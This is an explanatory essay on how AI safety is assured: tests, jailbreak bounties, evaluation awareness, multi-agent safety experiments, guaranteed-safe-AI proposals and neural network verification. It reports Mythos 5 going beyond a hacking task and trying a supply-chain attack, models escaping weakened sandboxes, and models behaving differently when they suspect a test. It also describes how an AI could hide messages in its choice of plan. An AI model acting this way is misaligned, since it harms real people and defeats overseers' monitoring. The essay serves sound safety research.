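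In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did, the company rates it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its argument therefore relies more on alignment training having worked than on monitors and sandboxes containing a model if that training failed. Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because the cybersecurity incidents have made it less certain.

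### Alignment training with the filters off

Testers usually switch off a model's cyber classifiers before a cybersecurity test to find out what the model can do, so the tests also give some idea of how well alignment training works without the classifiers.

In one test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. In one run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack.

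AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. Reasoning that the targets are simulated could make monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads it will find an innocent explanation for the attack.

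The 21% figure gives a rough idea of how much protection remains when the classifiers and a closed sandbox are missing, whether through a configuration error or by choice. It is not a failure rate for all the safeguards together. The public version of the model has classifiers that should stop many such tasks, and a properly closed sandbox would have kept the attack away from real people.

### How much effort an attack takes

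For misuse, the effort an attacker needs is a more informative measure than a failure rate, because attackers choose their attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large early trial in which Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a version of Claude with classifiers to answer them all. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

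That prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the team built a more practical version. Its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak.

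Vassilev's argument suggests that some prompt will get past any fixed set of guardrails. Trials like these estimate how much work it takes to find one. The 3,700 hours that produced a single universal jailbreak would be a lot of work for a curious individual, but not for an organisation that can pay two people for a year.

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, and protection varied between companies.

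If the earlier model took ten minutes, a 40-fold increase would mean just under seven hours, or one working day for one expert. That is real progress, but far short of making exploits impractical for most attackers. But AISI's testers are unusually skilled, so most people would need longer. The 40-fold figure also doesn't account for the chance that monitoring catches attackers before they finish.

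### What a clean record establishes

For accidents and loss of control, developers also need to know how often a system fails in ordinary use. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. The probability that *N* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

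(1 − *p*)*ᴺ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

A claim of one failure in a million therefore requires about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*N*, and the same claim requires about 4.7 million trials with no second failure. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because a system that handles ten million requests a day would fail ten times a day.

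Cost doesn't rule out testing on this scale. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Three million exchanges, each with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, would cost about $144,000. If each trial were a long task in which an agent read a million tokens and wrote 50,000, three million would cost about $30 million. Somebody would also have to check the results, and if the checking catches only half of all failures, finding none supports a bound on the failure rate of 6/*N* instead of 3/*N*.

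A requirement that is harder to meet is that the trials match the conditions of use. The uneventful transcripts among Anthropic's 481 million are poor evidence about what a model does when it has both a hacking task and an internet connection. The first pass flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and many of the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by all 481 million transcripts would give a rate below one in a hundred million, but when AISI gave Mythos 5 both a hacking task and an internet connection, it went beyond its instructions in about one run in five.

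Some important tests help decide how many safeguards a model needs, rather than producing a failure rate. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In an exercise where teams used Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with an estimate of 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

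Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, but objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

### Models that suspect a test

A test that otherwise matches real use may still fail to represent it if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, has become very common in at least some settings. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill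 et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Over the same period, behaviour in Anthropic's controlled tests improved sharply, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

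Evaluation awareness could explain all of that fall. In a pessimistic case, Mythos 5.2 behaves no better than Mythos 5, except that it never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. It would then have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to bring the rate from 39% down to 3.1%, and AISI's figure is higher, at 96%.

Other evidence makes the pessimistic case less likely. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to estimate how often awareness of a test affected its behaviour. The estimates cheema reports are 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If awareness had prevented misbehaviour in 43% of scenarios and nothing else had changed, the misbehaviour rate would have fallen to about 22%, not 3.1%. Opus 5.5 also did almost as well in the sandbox with less awareness. Better training probably explains much of the improvement, although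 the awareness and sandbox figures come from different tests, and a model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they recognise evaluations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being evaluated changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

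Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had concluded that they were simulated, and a model that reasons this way might be safer in real use than in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Their advice seems right, since Mythos 5 had bad reasons for its conclusion and could reason just as badly outside a test.

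Evaluation awareness also weakens the 3/*N* rule. Suppose a developer runs three million clean trials, the model suspects a test in 96% of them, and its good behaviour in those trials is no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Only 120,000 trials then count, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 40,000. The developer would need 75 million trials to get back to one in a million. Even this is optimistic, because the tests that a model fails to recognise may be unusual in other ways.

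A developer could make its trials informative again by showing that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, a property called evaluation invariance. Claude's constitution calls for this consistency. To demonstrate it, the developer would need to change the model's belief without changing the task, then compare the results.

### More checkers, less checking

Adding more checks to make up for unreliable ones can make each check less reliable, because each checker may leave the work to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with AI agents.

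In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two goals, catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms, so no program could meet both goals. The agents knew about both and had to decide how to trade them off.

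In some tests, one agent did all the work. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a system for recommending news articles, and the safety score was the share of recommendations that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, therefore doesn't show how it will behave in a team on another task.

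Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams. The coding agents kept to their own modules, as developers usually want, and no agent took charge of the whole program.

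They then tried several changes to the team. The table gives the average improvement in the sepsis score over the plain team, in percentage points, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after adjusting statistically for differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Improvement over the plain team | Improvement left after the adjustment |
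|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The adjustment removes 84% of the single agent's advantage, which supports the explanation. The improvement from the group chat was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The manager also wrote a safety document before dividing up the work. This document barely affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it apparently made them more cautious in their own modules, which would explain why it worked well combined with a lead.

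In the news task, adding both the document and the lead was again the most reliable change, but it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing also explained less of the gap there. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent.

These experiments have some weaknesses. Every agent was a Claude model. The model that read the sepsis transcripts knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced what it recorded, although its instructions required it to quote evidence for every behaviour. And the agents were building products, not guarding a dangerous model, so the results apply only indirectly to a stack of safeguards.

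Even so, a safety team might easily choose the measures that failed. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a separate reviewer to every coder, having the coders review one another, and sending all the work to the manager for review. They also told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. None of this reliably closed the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close it either, but giving one coder that responsibility and the power to act on it usually helped.

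## What a mathematical guarantee about an AI system says

Tests can bound how often an AI system fails, but only in conditions like the ones tested. Guaranteed safe AI is an attempt to cover untested conditions by reasoning about a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, is the main statement of the idea. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They trace the architecture to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

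### World model, specification and verifier

GS AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

Suppose a town draws its electricity through one line that can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). The town also has solar panels and a battery, and an AI system decides how to use the battery. The line carries whatever the town needs beyond its own supply:

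flow = demand − solar − battery

The world model consists of this equation and some limits. Over the next hour, demand will be between 80 and 110 MW, and the panels will supply between 0 and 30 MW. The specification is that the flow never exceeds 100 MW. If the AI plans to discharge the battery at 10 MW, the highest flow the model allows is 110 − 0 − 10 = 100 MW, so the plan passes. A plan to discharge it at 5 MW fails, because the flow could reach 105 MW. Without a world model, a verifier could only prove things about the AI's own outputs, for example that it never orders more than 20 MW from the battery.

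Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle two kinds of uncertainty. People can express Bayesian uncertainty as a probability, such as the chance that a generator breaks down. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody has a reliable probability, so the model only lists what could happen, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds in every case. The town's model treats sunshine this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing the same for human behaviour, since they doubt anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to inspect.

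The aim is a sound overapproximation, a model that includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a virus. To guarantee that it cannot infect people, she argues, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Too much caution makes a model useless. If the town's engineers allowed for a demand of 150 MW, no plan for a 20 MW battery would pass. Critics doubt that anyone can build models that are both sound and useful outside well-understood engineering.

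In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define a GS AI system formally as a combination of four things, (*π*, *m*, *ψ*, *V*):

- *π* is the policy, the rule by which the AI chooses an action, given what it has observed and done so far.
- *m* is the world model. For each state of the world and each action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- *ψ* is the specification, which gives the policy a score between 0 and 1 in that model.
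- *V* is the verifier, which computes or estimates the score.

The combination qualifies if the verifier's score falls within a permissible range. For the town, the score could be the lowest probability, across all the possibilities the model allows, that the line stays within its limit. The permissible range might be 0.998 to 1.

A GS AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a specification, relative to a model that covers all the system's effects that matter to that specification. The definition does not depend on how the developer built the AI or whether anyone understands its inner workings. It is also partly political, because the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.

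Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to have a maximum score, so that an AI can satisfy them completely and is under less pressure to keep optimising. For example, an AI can fully respect a line limit, whereas it could go on pursuing "as much safety as possible" forever.

Harm is much harder to define than an overloaded line. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues give every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and set a default utility, the level people would normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default is a normal electricity supply, worth 1, and the AI cuts off one street during a heatwave, which lowers the residents' utility to 0.8. The AI harmed them if discharging the battery would have kept them at 0.95, but not if every alternative would have blacked out the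 whole town.

Whether an action counts as harm depends heavily on the default. If the engineers set it at 0.7 because people expect trouble in a heatwave, cutting off the street is harmless by definition, even with a full battery. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. A specification might limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would otherwise have been unharmed.

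### Three scales of rigour

Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People judge by intuition | Improvised tests |
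| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
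| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | An estimate that would be right after unlimited computation |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, searching first where failures seem likeliest |
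| 8 | | | The same, with a limit on the error after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

At level 1, the town's world model would be a neural network trained on past measurements. It might predict ordinary days well but make wrong predictions with high confidence on an unusual one. At level 3, the model would consist of equations and probabilities checked by power engineers, and at level 4 somebody would also have proved that the equations are a sound simplification of the underlying physics. Level 5 is the top of the scale, but it suits only properties that don't depend on the world, such as a cap on what the AI can order from the battery. Nobody could prove at level 5 that the line stays below 100 MW, because in some possible worlds the town needs 500 MW.

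A level 2 specification could be the instruction "keep the grid safe", with a language model interpreting it. The 100 MW limit is at level 3. A level 4 rule might forbid switching on a line while an engineer is touching it. The rule would be written in formal logic, but a neural network would detect from camera images whether an engineer was there. At level 6, people would write out formally every way in which the controller must not endanger anyone.

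At level 1, verification means that engineers try a few storms in a simulator. At level 6, a computer samples scenarios from the model and would cover them all if it ran forever. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of an overload under the model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, only verifiers at levels 8, 9 and 10 provide strong guarantees. The tests of Claude described earlier would mostly rank at level 5 or below.

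A system can, for example, combine a very rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people who use it. A guarantee that depends on both is no more trustworthy than the weaker model.

### Kinds of guarantee

Critics sometimes assume that a guarantee must mean complete certainty. Ammann replies that proofs can establish different kinds of statement, and she distinguishes three.

A yes-or-no proof shows that something always or never happens, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time. The calculation for the 10 MW battery plan is a proof of this kind.

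A sound bound is a limit that a probability cannot exceed. Suppose the battery's electronics have at most a 0.2% chance of failing in any hour, and the verifier proves that the line can overload only if the electronics fail. The probability of an overload in any hour is then at most 0.2%. It may be much lower, because an overload also requires high demand and little sun.

Convergence is a weaker guarantee. A computer draws random scenarios from the world model and counts the overloads, and its estimate gets closer to the right answer the longer it runs. But the estimate from any particular run may still be far off. If one scenario in 10,000 leads to an overload, a run of 1,000 scenarios has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate would be zero. Ammann accepts that nobody can rely on a single estimate of this kind, although more computation makes it more trustworthy.

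Level 8 adds a formula for how wrong the estimate can still be. The 3/*N* rule from the previous section is similar, but it requires the trials to match the conditions of use. For a probability within the model, the computer meets this requirement by drawing the scenarios from that model, though the model may not match the world. Sampling also works only where the model supplies probabilities, and the town's model gives none for sunshine. For such cases, Dalrymple proposes an adversarial search for the worst values. He first planned to rely on sound bounds, but widened the programme to cover verifier levels 7 to 9, although level 7 falls short of a strong guarantee.

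None of these guarantees rules out all risk in the real world. Even a proof that the probability of failure is zero holds only relative to the world model, and Ammann states that GS AI does not promise "100% safety". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. It adds that existing methods could not yet provide strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

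### From a proposal to the power line

Dalrymple's 2024 plan named the balancing of electricity grids as a possible early demonstration. For the town, the process might go like this:

1. Power engineers write the world model and the specification with help from AI systems, and audit the result.
2. An AI system that nobody needs to trust proposes to discharge the battery at 10 MW for the next hour, and supplies a proof that the flow will not exceed 100 MW.
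3. A small, trusted program checks the proof and accepts the plan only if every step is valid.
4. While the plan runs, a runtime monitor compares measurements with the world model.
5. If they disagree, a backup controller takes over and disconnects a factory that steadily uses 20 MW and has agreed to this arrangement.
6. Before the hour is over, the AI must get a new plan accepted. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

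Most of the difficult work happens in the second step, and the AI does it. The checker can be tiny. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for the Metamath proof system that takes 300 lines of Python. People have to understand the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI or even its proof.

The monitor acts as soon as an assumption of the proof fails, even if there is no overload. Suppose demand reaches 111 MW while the panels supply 8 MW. The flow is 111 − 8 − 10 = 93 MW, which is safe. But the proof holds only if demand never exceeds 110 MW, so it no longer guarantees anything about the rest of the hour. The monitor therefore hands control to the backup controller, which disconnects the factory, and the flow falls to 73 MW. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply disabling a controller can be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so a GS AI system needs a trustworthy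 backup that can bring it to a safe state.

Like the Airlock's guarantee, such a proof can hold for any AI, however intelligent or hostile. The proof in *Containment Verification* (2026) does so because it represents the AI only by the action it sends at each step and covers every possible action. The guarantee still assumes that events in the model correspond to the system's real effects.

An AI could also hide a message in its choice among plans that pass every check. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, the choice could carry ten bits of information, or 240 bits a day with hourly plans. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the plan or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. The engineers could ensure that only one plan is correct by asking for the cheapest acceptable plan, with a fixed rule for ties. A commenter on Ammann's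 post notes that the AI might still signal through the time it takes to answer.

### Checking that the backup can still recover

Engineers already pair software they can't fully verify with backup controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches an unverified main controller and switches to a verified backup when it detects danger ahead. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the plane rolls and pulls up.

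Verifying a backup controller can be difficult too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require this, in which neither controller has to be reliable. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with that command and ends in a state where the system can stay safe forever. For example, a drone might land or a car might stop at the side of the road. A decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the system. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed.

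The proof of safety is by induction, like the proof about the array program. The module starts with a safe sequence of commands. At each step, it either replaces that sequence with another safe one or carries out the next command, and the remaining sequence is still safe. So if the module is correct and the model is accurate, the system never enters a forbidden state, however badly both controllers behave.

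A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the module accepts the main controller's commands. It accepts all of them if the main controller proposes only commands from which the system can recover, the backup controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle, with neural networks to avoid collisions. When 15 aircraft relied on the networks alone, two collided. With the decision module added, no two aircraft came closer than 1,500.5 feet, against a required 1,500. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the planes 5,342 feet apart, while the module let them pass at 1,600 feet and disturbed their routes less. The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft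 leaves almost no room for an error in the model, but the required distance was itself well above the 500 feet that defines a near collision.

Ammann sees this design as an answer to two objections to GS AI: that guarantees will cover only very short periods and that nobody can fully specify safety. A verifier has to show only that the next step or two will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover, rather than that the AI's whole strategy is safe.

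In the town, the checker would need proof that the flow stays below 100 MW for the next five minutes, and that disconnecting the factory would be enough to keep it there afterwards. A plan that empties the battery could pass, because without the factory the flow would be at most 110 − 20 = 90 MW, but it would fail if it also released the factory from its agreement.

The design depends on the system having a safe state to end up in, which is easy to describe for a drone or a battery but much harder for an AI system that runs a company.

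### How long a guarantee lasts

Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI meets the specification for *n* steps relative to that model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the real world:

probability of meeting the specification ≥ (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*

The proof applies as long as events match the model. They match for one step with probability at least 1 − *e*, for two steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)², and so on. The table shows the case where *e* = 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 steps, and the controller makes a decision every five minutes.

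| Steps | Time | Probability of meeting the specification, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 days | 90% |
| 10,000 | 35 days | 37% |
| 105,120 | 1 year | 0.003% |

A model that is right 99.99% of the time therefore supports almost no guarantee over a year. A 99% guarantee over that period would require *e* to be about one in ten million.

These are minimum figures, and the real probability may be much higher. An error in the model may cause no harm, as when demand reached 111 MW and the line was still safe. Errors may also cluster. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong from the start and is otherwise always right, the guarantee holds with at least 99.99% probability for any number of steps. But the formula requires the chance of an error to stay below *e* whatever happened in earlier steps. If *e* is only the overall chance of an error at each step,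 the safe minimum is 1 − *ne*, which is still 90% after 1,000 steps but zero after 10,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest running a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This helps because the model can be corrected between periods, and the backup can take over when the monitor finds a mismatch. Without these measures, dividing 10,000 steps into ten periods of 1,000 makes no difference, since ten periods at 90% still give about 37%. If the measures catch 99% of model errors before they do harm, the effective *e* falls to one in a million, and the minimum over 10,000 steps rises to 99%. Shorter periods are also easier to verify, because less can happen in them.

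### Provably compliant systems

A year before the GS AI paper, Tegmark and Omohundro made a more ambitious proposal. They define a provably compliant system as hardware, software, a social system or any combination of these that provably meets formal specifications. They expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms and find proofs, but think networks are generally too messy to verify. Other AI tools would therefore rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code, which would run in the network's place.

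Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks is in learning rather than in running what they have learned. They acknowledge, though, that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, and that by then it may be too late. As an alternative, they propose having a second AI study the first one's network from the outside.

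The code would run on provably compliant hardware, such as chips that run only programs that come with a proof. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks whether certain conditions hold before it allows a physical action, such as a drone taking off. A "meta-contract" controls how people can change the contracts, for example by a vote. Chips could have an expiry date or work only in certain places. Others might need a steady supply of digital tokens, and a regulator could stop an AI system by withholding them. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, think controls like these may be feasible even if the most ambitious parts of GS AI are not.

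The structure would start with simple parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof based on physical laws that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems, whose proofs would build on the proofs of the parts. A device that detected an intruder would erase its cryptographic keys, but an attacker who can't take over the device might still disable it by triggering the erasure. Most of the foundations don't exist yet. Tegmark and Omohundro, who also note the erasure problem, list unsolved problems that include a practical theory of provably compliant hardware, sensors whose readings people can trust, and proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack.

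Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect physical theory can't alone show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro describes a more modest goal for DNA synthesis machines than proving each sequence safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can make nothing else. This is far easier to specify, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

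A GS AI guarantee covers one system in one use, and it may be probabilistic. The town could adopt such a guarantee for its battery even if no other town did. Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees that hold against any intelligence, however great, and their plan depends on the global hardware standards described earlier.

### Where the approach fits

Ammann thinks GS AI suits fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Her examples are managing electricity grids, supply chains and research and development. She does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. It is also a poor fit where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, such as how one person responds to an AI's advice. Large groups, such as thousands of households switching on their kettles, are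 easier to model because individual differences can average out.

Dalrymple's criteria for early demonstrations are similar. A problem should be hard mainly because it has many interacting parts, rather than because scientists don't understand it or can't measure it. There should also be an existing method to compare against, and a need for trust that currently prevents the use of AI.

Ammann also limits the kind of AI that the approach is meant to contain. GS AI should be safe to use with systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm, but not with systems that could discover new physical principles by computation alone, because such a system might exploit an effect that the world model leaves out. Ammann describes GS AI as a way to contain a system securely and still get useful work out of it, not as a way to give it good goals.

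In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates describe well-understood, closed fields when they argue that GS AI is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann's post contains a partial answer, which is that one process could produce many narrow applications, and that secure software, power grids and water supplies would leave a hostile person or AI with fewer targets. That would make attacks harder, but it wouldn't make a general-purpose assistant safe. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet such strict conditions. Dalrymple's target in 2024 was more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

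ARIA has since changed its programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that general AI systems were improving too fast for specialised ones to be worth building. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI* from May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains that ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. She also thinks countries are less likely than before to agree in time to require a verified gatekeeper for powerful AI.

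The plan now starts with cybersecurity and will extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. It still includes systems in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller are certified together. Dalrymple has turned to moral realism as a path to aligned AI, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are objectively true.

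## What has been proved about neural networks and software

A proof about an AI system can cover the trained network or the ordinary software and hardware around it. The network is a set of weights, and a separate program uses them to calculate an answer. Engineers could prove that this program does the arithmetic correctly and never writes outside its memory. But the proof would hold whether the program ran a harmless model or one with a backdoor, because the two models differ only in their weights.

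Debates about guaranteed safety often run these two kinds of proof together, although they use different methods and have had very different success.

### Every small change to an input

The property that researchers most often try to prove about a network is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input alters the output. Suppose a network labels photographs by giving every possible label a score and choosing the highest. For a photograph *x*₀ that it labels "stop sign", the property is:

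for every image *x* whose pixels each differ from *x*₀ by at most *ε*, the score of "stop sign" is higher than the score of any other label

Even when *ε* is tiny, there are too many such images to test one by one, so a verification tool calculates limits on the scores for the whole set at once.

A network with two units is enough to show how this works. The input *x* is a sensor reading between −1 and 1. Each unit passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero, as units in many real networks do:

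*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The tool has to prove that the output *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This limit is too high because it allows both units to reach 1 together, whereas one of them is always zero. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, then *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

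Splitting makes verification take a lot of computation, because each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. Fifty such units could require 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Tools that start from tighter limits need far fewer splits. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2024. It encloses each unit's behaviour between straight lines, adjusts the lines to make the limits as tight as possible, and splits only the cases that remain unclear.

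The largest network in the 2023 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but these had only about 70,000 weights. A language model with three billion weights, which is small by current standards, is about 20 times the size of VGG-16 and about 40,000 times the size of those transformers.

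Robustness proofs are limited by their narrow coverage as well as by the size of the network. Each proof covers one photograph and slightly altered versions of it, so a new photograph needs a new proof. Text has no obvious counterpart to a small change in a pixel, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. A jailbreak may also have no words in common with the requests that a developer tested. A tool that could handle the largest language models would still not show that a model refuses dangerous requests.

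### Understanding a network to shorten the proof

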